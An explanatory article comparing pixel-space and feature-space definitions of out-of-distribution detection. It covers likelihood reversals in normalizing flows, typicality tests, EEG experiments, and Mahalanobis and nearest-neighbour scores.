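# Out-of-Distribution Detection in Pixel Space and in Feature Space: Which Definition Asks the Right Question

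## What out-of-distribution detection asks, and the places it can be measured

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that do not resemble a machine-learning model's training data. Engineers treat the training data as samples from a probability distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier should reject the selfies, but without a detector it will label them as dishes.

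The classifier names a dish because it can't output anything else. A classifier for cats and dogs computes one raw score per class, and a final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The probabilities always add up to one across the classes that the designers listed. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the premise that no other classes exist the closed-set assumption. Given a photograph of an airplane, such a network must divide 100% between cat and dog, and the split can be uneven. The exponential turns small leads into large ones, so a cat score four points above the dog score gives cat a probability of 98%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain that an airplane can produce such a lead because training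 rewards only the features that separate cats from dogs, and an airplane may have some of those features while looking like neither animal.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then fed it random noise. The classifier gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

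Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the problem gets worse with distance for a very common kind of network. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, and a network that uses them is piecewise linear: it divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies one linear formula in each. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, every class score changes linearly with α, the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit, and the softmax probability of the leading class tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no region gives two classes identical weights. Pixels have a bounded range, so the theorem does not apply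 directly to real images, but overconfidence occurs there too. Hein and colleagues' classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A detector supplies the missing option. It computes a score s(x) for each input x, higher for stranger inputs, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold λ. A doctor then looks at the scan, or the driver takes the wheel. The simplest score, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses the highest softmax probability, which the classifier already computes, and treats low values as suspicious. Detection requires only that the scores differ between the two groups, and the digit classifier was usually even more confident on real digits than the 91% it gave noise. Against the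 noise, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.90.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It covers all thresholds, which suits comparisons between methods, but a working system uses a single threshold λ. Engineers rarely have the OOD inputs in advance, so they can set λ using ID data, for example so that 95% of ID inputs pass. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that also pass at that setting.

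The two metrics can give very different impressions of the same detector. When Hein and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence to tell CIFAR-10 test images from house numbers, the AUROC was a respectable 0.85, but the FPR95 was 0.78, so nearly four in five house numbers passed as ID. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Scores computed from those models' outputs had an average FPR95 above 0.60.

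Some papers reverse the metric by counting OOD inputs as the positive class. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a suite of standard tests, FPR@95 is therefore the share of ID inputs that set off a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Neither version accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that passes 95% of ID inputs produces about fifty false alarms for every OOD input.

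### Kinds of shift

Inputs can differ from the training data through semantic shift or covariate shift. Semantic shift changes what an input shows, as with the selfie in the food classifier. Covariate shift changes how it is shown but not its correct label, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred. Researchers have not agreed on which shifts should matter. Zhang and colleagues count the blurred dog as in-distribution because its label is unchanged, while Valdenegro-Toro counts dogs of a breed missing from the training set as OOD.

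Researchers also grade OOD inputs by difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs clearly differ from it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs of apples and bottles are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured the softmax baseline's AUROC at 0.76 on near-OOD images and 0.85 on far-OOD images.

That gap is partly due to how the test sets are grouped. In the first version of the test suite, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD data had only semantic shift, while far-OOD data also had an obvious covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to separate near from far by content across ImageNet's thousand classes, so for ImageNet they sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" there means "hard for existing detectors" by definition. The same dataset can therefore get different labels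 in different papers. Valdenegro-Toro lists iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, as near-OOD for ImageNet, while Zhang and colleagues list it as far-OOD.

### Four definitions

Defining a score also means choosing where in the system to measure strangeness. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency lists three targets for monitoring a running system: the input, the output and the internal representation between them.

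For images, the input space has one coordinate per pixel and colour channel, so a CIFAR-10 photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The encoder is the part of the network that turns this point into a shorter vector of features, φ(x). One feature of a cat-dog network might take high values for pointed ears. Detectors usually use the features from the layer just before the output, because the class scores depend on the input only through these features. One can fit a density model in either space to estimate how concentrated the training data are around each point. For example, the density of adult heights is high near 170 centimetres and almost zero at 250.

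Zhang and colleagues could not find a formal definition of an OOD distribution, even in the seminal papers. They proposed that regions holding nearly all of the OOD distribution's probability must hold practically none of the training distribution's. Photographs of cars meet this condition against a data set of animals, but two bell curves never do, however far apart their centres, because each has some density everywhere. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the term as ambiguous and separate four types of OOD data, such as transformed and related distributions. A detector receives one input at a time, and a single input has no distribution of its own, so the definitions below address the narrower question of when one input x counts as OOD.

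| Definition | x is OOD when | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Input-space | x itself has low density under the training distribution, or falls outside the region where samples almost always land | −log p(x) ≥ λ, or x ∉ typical set of p |
| Feature-space | the features of x have low density, or lie far from the training features | −log p_φ(φ(x)) ≥ λ, or d(φ(x), training features) ≥ λ |
| Likelihood-ratio | x more probably came from some other distribution | q(x) / p(x) ≥ λ |
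| Error-based | the model's output on x is likely to be wrong | P(f(x) ≠ Ω(x)) ≥ λ |

Here p is the density of the training distribution, p_φ the density of its features, q the density of the alternative distribution, f the model and Ω(x) the correct answer. Each row has its own λ.

The input-space definition is the most literal reading of the term. It has two versions, one based on density and one on typicality, because the two can disagree in high dimensions and because density models sometimes assign higher density to OOD images than to ID ones. Defenders of the definition have to explain this paradox. The feature-space definition is usually stated as a distance. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far φ(x) lies from the average features of the nearest class, relative to how much the training features vary in that direction.

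Zhang and Wischik favour the ratio in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. If inputs come equally often from p and q, the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when x is more likely to have come from q. The notation in the last row comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). That paper defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, and an ideal monitor as one that flags every input outside that set.

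Replacing the classifier can change the verdicts on an input in the feature-space and error-based rows, even when the input and the training data stay the same, because a new network has different features and makes different mistakes. The verdicts in the input-space and likelihood-ratio rows don't change.

Another common definition is that x is OOD when its true label is not among the training labels. A classifier restricted to those labels is always wrong on such an input, so the error-based definition also counts it as OOD. But the error-based definition includes ordinary mistakes on training classes too, which Hendrycks and Gimpel treated as a separate problem.

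### A two-coordinate example

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. In the training data they are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correct label depends only on the sign of x₁, so a classifier can label every input correctly with an encoder that keeps only x₁, φ(x) = x₁. Now suppose the classifier receives two inputs, A = (1, 8) and B = (6, 0).

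The log density of an input is −log 2π − (x₁² + x₂²)/2, which decreases with distance from the centre. We can therefore use distance in place of density in both the full space and the feature space.

| Distance from the centre | A = (1, 8) | B = (6, 0) | Threshold passing 95% of ID inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In input space | 8.06 | 6 | 2.45 |
| In feature space | 1 | 6 | 1.96 |

The input-space detector flags both inputs, while the feature-space detector flags only B. Small changes to their thresholds would not make them agree on A. In input space, a training sample lands as far out as A about once in 130 trillion draws. In feature space, nearly a third of training samples lie at least as far out as A, so a detector that flagged A would have to flag them too.

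We can't compute the likelihood ratio without choosing an alternative q. If q is the same bell curve with its centre moved to (0, 8), the ratio is e³² at A and e⁻³² at B, so only A looks OOD. If the centre is at (6, 0), the ratio is e⁻¹² at A and e¹⁸ at B, so only B does. Under the error-based definition, neither input is OOD as long as the sign of x₁ still determines the label, because the classifier is then right on both. A softmax classifier's confidence would grow with the size of x₁, so it would be higher on B than on A.

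Whether a detector should flag A depends on what x₂ represents. If x₂ is the brightness of the background, A is an ordinary object in a very bright photograph, its label is unaffected, and the feature-space detector is right not to flag it. If a large x₂ marks an object of an unknown kind, neither label fits A, and the detector should have flagged it. The error-based verdict differs between the two cases because the sign of x₁ gives a correct answer only in the first, but the distances in the table are the same in both.

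Trained networks can come close to this toy encoder. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) split an input into class features and independent domain features, as the example splits x₁ from x₂. Knowing that an image is an X-ray helps distinguish it from a handwritten digit, but does not help diagnose the patient when every training image is an X-ray. They prove that under idealised training on a single domain, the encoder keeps no information about the domain features.

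Real encoders also produce less clear cases. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, then tested detectors on images with ink marks, which the training images lacked. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions in colour, than for black ink. Unlike x₂, the ink's colour affects the features, but Anthony and colleagues found that it does so mostly along directions in which the training features already vary a great deal. The Mahalanobis distance gives these directions the least weight. By the reasoning about brightness, a detector could ignore ink marks because they do not change the diagnosis, but they also made the classifier less accurate.

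## The case for defining it on the input itself

Black ink was hard to detect in Anthony and colleagues' experiment because of how one network arranged its features. A definition based on pixels does not depend on a network, because the training distribution is over inputs and exists before anyone trains a classifier. Two hospitals that train different networks on the same scans would therefore agree on which new scans are unusual. The airplane that Li and colleagues imagine fooling a cat-dog network should also stand out, because the training photographs include no airplanes and so its density should be close to zero.

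In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) add that the quantity a classifier estimates, the probability of each label given the input, is undefined where the training distribution has zero density. A score computed from the classifier therefore has to extrapolate on those inputs, where a detector matters most. The density is still defined there and equals zero. If ID and OOD inputs never coincide, a perfect density model separates them completely, with an AUROC of 1.

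Most later work starts from a rule that goes back to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Industrial users had trouble showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error. The rule is to fit a density model to the training inputs and withhold the network's prediction when the density at a new input falls below a threshold. Few or no training examples come from such low-density regions, so the network has little basis for a prediction there. Bishop demonstrated a measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

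### From an image to an alarm

One common density model for photographs is a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns images into random noise and can run backwards to turn noise into images. It computes the density of an image x in three steps.

1. The flow converts x into a vector z = f(x) with the same number of coordinates, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Training pushes these vectors towards a standard normal distribution, whose density p_Z has a simple formula.
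2. The formula gives the density at z.
3. A correction accounts for stretching. If f spreads a small region around x over a larger region around z, the same probability is more concentrated at x than at z. The determinant of f's matrix of derivatives measures the stretch.

On a logarithmic scale, the correction is a sum:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

In one dimension, suppose f doubles every number. It maps the input 0.5 to 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242. Because of the doubling, the density at 0.5 is twice that, 0.484. The log-likelihood of an image x is log p(x).

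The determinant would be slow to compute for an arbitrary network, which is why many flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image unchanged and feeds it to a small network, which predicts a shift t and a log scale s for every value in the other part. The layer adds t to each of those values and multiplies the result by eˢ. The log-determinant is then the sum of the s values.

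Training maximises the average log-likelihood of the training images. A density must integrate to one, so raising it in some places lowers it in others, and one would expect the density of OOD images to fall. Engineers then use held-out ID images to set a threshold λ, and flag a new image as OOD when −log p(x) ≥ λ.

### House numbers score higher than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this expectation in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and compared its log-likelihoods for CIFAR-10 test images with those for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They repeated the design with Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and the MNIST digits. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of coordinates, so a lower figure means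 a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (ID) | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (OOD) | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (ID) | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST (OOD) | 1.833 |

The OOD images had the higher likelihood in both pairs. Over all 3,072 coordinates, the average log-likelihood of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher than that of the photographs, so their geometric mean density was about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high. Bishop's rule would accept the house numbers and flag the photographs.

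The whole distribution of SVHN log-likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few outliers did not cause the result. The result also appeared in two other kinds of density model: PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and the variational autoencoder, which reconstructs images from a short code. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and neither would stopping the training early. Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than SVHN, so the reversal occurred in only one direction. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

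Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to the spread of pixel values. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixels, but SVHN's house numbers vary less around them. Summed over all pixels, the variance in the first colour channel is 49.6 for SVHN and 61.9 for CIFAR-10. For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, they derived an approximation in which the set with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood, whatever the flow's parameters. Turning images greyer shrinks their variance, and this raised their likelihood, as the analysis predicts.

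This can happen even with a perfect density model. Suppose ID inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and OOD inputs follow a normal distribution with the same centre but half the standard deviation. ID inputs lie about 55.4 from the centre and OOD inputs about 27.7. The ID log density falls by half the squared distance from the centre, so it is higher for the OOD inputs by (55.4² − 27.7²)/2, or about 1,152. Researchers disagree about whether CIFAR-10 and SVHN are like this, in which case the density rule would fail even with a perfect model, or whether the models have learned the wrong density.

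### The shell where samples land

ID inputs in this example stay away from the centre, where the density is highest, because there is very little space near it. The share of samples at a given distance depends on the density multiplied by the space at that distance, and in 3,072 dimensions that space grows with the 3,071st power of the distance. The density falls as the space grows, and their product peaks at about √3,072, or 55.4. About 95% of samples land in a thin shell between 54.0 and 56.8 from the centre, and fewer than one in a trillion land within 50 of it.

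The shell is the typical set of this distribution. More generally, an input is typical if −log p(x) is close to its average over the distribution, which is the entropy H. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that a detector should check whether an input is in the model's typical set, not whether it has high density. Typicality would explain why Glow, after training on CIFAR-10, never generated anything like a house number even though it gave house numbers a high density.

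Their test takes a batch of M inputs and computes

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − Ĥ |

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training images. To set the threshold, they drew many batches from held-out ID images and recorded how far each batch strayed from Ĥ. The test flags a new batch that strays further than 99% of those did, in either direction, so it catches likelihoods that are suspiciously high as well as low ones.

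With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged every SVHN batch and only 1% of CIFAR-10 batches when each batch had ten images. With two images per batch, it flagged 42% of SVHN batches. The result for batches of ten is less useful than it looks, because a detector usually has to classify one image at a time and real batches may mix ID and OOD images.

The test also fails when OOD images have ordinary likelihoods. For Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the log-likelihoods of CelebA and CIFAR-10 images peaked at almost the same value, and the average for CIFAR-10 was closer to Ĥ than the average for new portraits. A more literal version of the shell idea, which measures how far the noise vector z lies from the sphere of radius √3,072, did worse on the house numbers in SVHN. It flagged only 35% of SVHN batches even when each held 25 images.

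Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) built another test on typicality. They transformed training images into white noise and flagged any input that did not look like white noise after the same transformation. The test worked, and they took this as a sign that the density model is not necessarily wrong when likelihood tests fail. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath read such successes differently, because a two-sided test catches images with abnormally high likelihoods whether those likelihoods come from the true distribution or from a faulty model. The tests' success therefore does not show which explanation is right.

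They also question why the typical set should be the boundary. Suppose a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, which is about 850 billion times more probable than any particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails, yet it lies outside the typical set. Replacing one of the 75-head sequences in the typical set with all heads gives a set of the same size that holds slightly more probability. Small size and high coverage therefore do not single out the typical set. All heads still looks suspicious, but perhaps only because we can easily imagine a two-headed coin, which introduces a second distribution.

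### Entropy and overlap

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, reach a similar conclusion without typical sets. If inputs come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under a model p_θ is

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − H[Q]

The KL divergence, KL(Q ‖ p_θ), measures how badly the model fits Q and is zero when the two are identical. The entropy of Q, H[Q], is low when the inputs are concentrated or repetitive. Detection requires only the KL divergence, but log-likelihood also includes the entropy.

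In the example with two normal distributions, the mismatch lowers the OOD inputs' average log density by 977 relative to the ID inputs, but their lower entropy raises it by 2,129, which gives the net advantage of 1,152 found above. SVHN appears simpler than CIFAR-10, so it plausibly has lower entropy, which would also explain why the reversal runs in only one direction. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms on real images because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Their formula compares averages, but they show that individual images will follow the same order with high probability if the gap is large compared with the variation in log-likelihoods.

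Typicality and entropy can explain a perfect model's failure only if the CIFAR-10 distribution can produce house numbers, however rarely. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath find this implausible, since nobody would expect a house number even after infinitely many draws. If they are right, the true density of a house number is zero, and a perfect model would give it a log-likelihood of minus infinity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that real models don't do this, so poor fit may be part of the problem. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath admit that no test can confirm their assumption.

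They also point out that, if overlap is real, a more accurate density model is not always a better detector. They treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, drew 40,000 images from it and trained a second Glow on those images. The second model fit worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the first, but it detected CelebA portraits better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

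### Smooth images and neighbouring pixels

Other researchers asked which properties of an image affect its likelihood. According to Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Ren and colleagues (2019) argued that background pixels dominate the likelihood. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argued more generally that simpler images get higher likelihoods. They took random noise, averaged it over blocks of pixels and scaled the result back to the original size. Increasing only the block size made the images smoother and raised their likelihoods.

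They then compressed ordinary images with standard programs such as PNG and found that images with smaller files had higher likelihoods. The correlation was so strong that file size alone would detect OOD images with about the same accuracy as likelihood. This correlation is expected because −log₂ p(x) is roughly the number of bits an ideal compressor based on the model would need to store x. Both groups corrected their scores by comparing the density with a second density.

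Complexity predicts which images will score highly but does not explain why a flow assigns high likelihood to simple images unlike its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the coupling layers. A large s raises the likelihood but pushes z far from the centre unless the shift t first cancels most of the pixel value. Training therefore favours layers that accurately predict the pixels they change. In many flows, those pixels alternate with unchanged ones like the squares of a checkerboard, so neighbouring colours are enough for a good prediction. This works on almost any image with smooth patches. A flow trained only on clothing accurately predicted the pixels of handwritten digits.

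To remove the shortcut, the researchers made each layer predict one half of the image from the other. This failed because the flow's first layer encoded information about one half in the other, and the next layer decoded it. Narrowing the small networks inside the layers worked better. With a bottleneck of 50 values or fewer, a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave clothing a much higher likelihood than digits. The same change helped a flow trained on CelebA, but it still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than portraits.

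Flows can separate the datasets if training explicitly lowers the likelihood of the OOD set, so they do not lack capacity. Kirichenko and colleagues also proved that for any density and any finite set of OOD images, another density exists that agrees with the first on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the OOD images. Both densities give the same training likelihood, so the architecture and training procedure must determine which one a flow learns. This account fits flows well, but coupling layers cannot be the whole explanation, because PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder show the same reversal without them.

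### Small errors that reverse the ranking

A density model can be almost perfect as a generator and still rank OOD inputs as the most likely. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath imagine a training distribution that is uniform over a million images, and 10,000 OOD images that it never produces. If a model moves 1% of the probability to the OOD images and spreads it evenly, each OOD image becomes slightly more likely than each in-distribution image.

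| | True probability of each image | Model's probability of each image |
|---|---|---|
| ID images | 1 in a million | 0.99 in a million |
| OOD images | 0 | 1 in a million |

The model now assigns every OOD image a higher likelihood than any ID image, yet 99% of its samples are ID, and its average log-likelihood on ID images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With 100 OOD images, moving just over 0.01% of the probability would produce the same ranking. The example works only if there are far fewer OOD images than ID images, which is plausible for house numbers because smooth images allow fewer combinations of pixels than textured ones.

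Maximum-likelihood training encourages such errors. It penalises a model heavily for giving a training image too little density but only slightly for placing density where there are no training images. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to data. The best fit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its density is highest at 0, even though 0 is highly atypical of the data. Data clustered around −1 and 1 would produce this fit.

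Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, object that likelihoods also fail to separate OOD images from images the model generated. A model by definition fits its own samples perfectly, so poor fit seems unable to explain this failure. The objection does not refute estimation error, because the same pattern appears in the million-image example, where nearly all of the model's samples have a probability of 0.99 in a million, slightly below that of the OOD images. *Resultant* (2024), which proposes another likelihood-based detector, still describes the fundamental cause as unresolved.

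If the true density of house numbers is zero, the density version of the input-space definition is right and the models need fixing. If house numbers instead lie in a high-density region that almost never produces samples, the density version misclassifies them, and only the typicality version can be right.

### The same reversal in brain recordings

The reversal also occurs in newer models and in data other than photographs. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, studied electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained a density model without labels on two-second segments from a hospital's collection of EEGs from more than 2,300 people. They then altered test segments in ways that could happen by accident, such as using the wrong sampling rate, applying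 a filter or swapping electrodes.

Their model used flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion, the method today's image generators use to turn noise into pictures in many small steps. Their results are therefore indirect evidence of how diffusion models would rank CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The table gives AUROCs for three scores from the density model and for the softmax confidence of a separate classifier trained to recognise abnormal EEGs.

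| Change to the recording | Likelihood | Typicality | Noise-space test | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.989 | 0.383 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 | 0.511 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz filtered out | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.604 | 0.514 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.942 | 0.526 |
| Voltages measured against one electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.998 | 0.517 |

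The first two changes smooth the signal, and likelihood fails on them as it did on house numbers. When the high frequencies were missing, a degraded segment had a higher likelihood than a random clean one about 98% of the time. Completely flat segments had the highest likelihoods, as the constant-colour images did. Likelihood does detect shuffled channels and the changed reference electrode, so the failure comes from smoothing, not from damage in general.

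More training data made likelihood-based detection worse on the 200 Hz recordings. This is evidence against a shortage of data as the cause of poor detection, although errors from the architecture or the training objective could persist with any amount of data.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) introduced the noise-space test. A flow maps each ID input to what should look like a random draw from a normal distribution with independent coordinates. A two-second EEG segment from 19 electrodes provides 3,800 values to compare with that distribution. The test can therefore judge one input at a time, and it uses more information than the single log-likelihood that typicality uses. Two of the test's inventors also ran the EEG comparison, and they created the OOD data artificially, so the test's lead needs confirmation on naturally occurring shifts.

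The results still support the input-based case, because most of these changes barely affected the classifier's own confidence. When Bomatter and Gouk mixed clean recordings with an equal number sampled at 200 Hz, the classifier's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.5%. Rejecting low-confidence inputs raised accuracy only to 69.3%. The noise-space test rejected about half of the mixture, and accuracy on the rest was 80.7%.

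## The case for defining it on a network's learned features

Recording faults like those in the EEG study change the signal itself, so a score on the raw input can catch them. But people who use an image classifier usually worry about unfamiliar content, and pixel distance is a poor guide to content. In a row of 100 pixels that alternate between black (0) and white (1), shifting the stripes by one pixel changes every value, so the shifted row is at a distance of √100 = 10 from the original. A row of plain grey (0.5) is at a distance of only 5, which makes it closer to the original than the shifted row is, even though the shifted row has the same stripes.

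*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) argues that photographs behave the same way. In pixel space they cluster by colour, brightness and texture, so pictures of different things can be close together and pictures of the same thing far apart. An encoder can undo this if it is trained to give similar features to all pictures of cats, wherever the cat is in the frame.

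According to *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023), people who look for anomalies want events that are both rare and interesting, which are quite different goals. Density measures only rarity, and in pixel space every photograph of a tree is rare because no other has the same arrangement of leaves. Representation learning is meant to keep the variation that people find meaningful and drop the rest, so a rare feature value is more likely to matter. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (2022) credits better representations with most of the field's recent gains.

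Some researchers who studied pixel densities have also turned to features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Adaptive Computer Vision* (2023) reports that Kirichenko and colleagues traced the failure of flows to correlations between neighbouring pixels and suggested training a flow on another network's features instead.

### Distance to the class means

The Mahalanobis score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It needs no retraining. One runs the training images through a finished classifier, averages the features of each class c to get a mean μ_c, and computes one covariance matrix Σ for how features vary around their own class mean. The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class:

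M(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

If the features are uncorrelated, this means dividing each feature's deviation by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, the score also determines the density of φ(x) under the nearest class, since the log density is −M(x)/2 plus a constant.

Suppose a cat-dog network has two features. Cats average (0, 0) and dogs average (12, 0), and within each class the features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. About 95% of training features then lie within a Mahalanobis distance of 2.45 of their class mean. If cats and dogs are equally common, the matching softmax classifier's cat logit exceeds its dog logit by half the amount by which the squared distance to the dog mean exceeds the squared distance to the cat mean.

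| Features of the input | Ordinary distance to the cat mean | Mahalanobis distance to the cat mean | Cat's lead over dog in the classifier's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| (−20, 0) | 20 | 10 | 78 |

Only the first input passes. The second is closer to the cats in ordinary distance, but it differs from them in a feature that hardly varies in the training data. The third resembles no training image, yet the classifier's confidence is higher for it than for an average cat, whose lead is 18. Lee and colleagues cite such overconfidence far from the data as their reason for measuring features instead of the classifier's output.

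They justify the bell curves by noting that bell-curve classes with a shared covariance lead to exactly the formula that a softmax classifier uses. But features with other shapes can also lead to a softmax, so using one doesn't show that the features follow bell curves. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on the features of each class and found that they were not normally distributed.

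The score still outperformed softmax confidence when Lee and colleagues tested it on a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD set. The AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.94, and the share of house numbers caught at the threshold that passes 95% of ID images rose from 32% to 55%. They then nudged each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it, which separates ID from OOD images further, and added up scores from every layer of the network. Together, these two additions raised the AUROC to 0.99 and the share caught to 96%.

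The second addition, the use of early layers, complicates the case for defining OOD by content. On several OOD sets, early layers, which stay closer to the raw input, detected OOD examples better than the final layer. Lee and colleagues expected early layers to help because they carry more information specific to the input.

### Distance to the nearest training features

Sun and colleagues dropped the bell curves altogether. Their detector stores the features of the training images and asks how far a new input is from its k-th nearest neighbour among them:

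1. Rescale every feature vector to length 1, z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖.
2. Compute the distance from the new input's z to each stored one and sort the distances.
3. Take the k-th smallest, r_k(x), and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold that passes 95% of ID images.

The method fails without the rescaling because ID images tend to produce longer feature vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose the three training features are (10, 0), (9.6, 2.8) and (16, 12), and k is 2.

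| New input | Length | Distance to second neighbour, raw | Distance to second neighbour, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (24, 10), similar direction to the training features | 26 | 16.1 | 0.25 |
| (0, 5), different direction | 5 | 11.2 | 1.20 |

Without rescaling, the familiar input looks stranger than the unfamiliar one. On ImageNet, rescaling cut the FPR95 by 61 percentage points.

The distance r_k from z to its k-th nearest training point also gives an estimate of the density near z. Since k of the n training points lie within r_k of z, the density there is roughly k/n divided by the volume of that neighbourhood. Rescaled vectors with m features lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions, so the estimate is proportional to k / (n · r_k^(m−1)). A large r_k therefore means a low density, whatever shape the classes have.

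Sun and colleagues compared the scores on the same networks, using both ordinary training and contrastive training, which explicitly pulls the features of a class together. The figures are FPR95 (lower is better), averaged over several OOD sets.

| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax confidence | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary | Nearest neighbour | 0.29 | 0.55 |
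| Contrastive | Mahalanobis | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Contrastive | Nearest neighbour | 0.11 | 0.38 |

They attribute the poor Mahalanobis results on ImageNet to its thousand classes, which make the bell-curve assumption less plausible. Results also vary in ways the averages don't show. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score accepted only 9% of house-number images, while the nearest-neighbour score accepted 28%.

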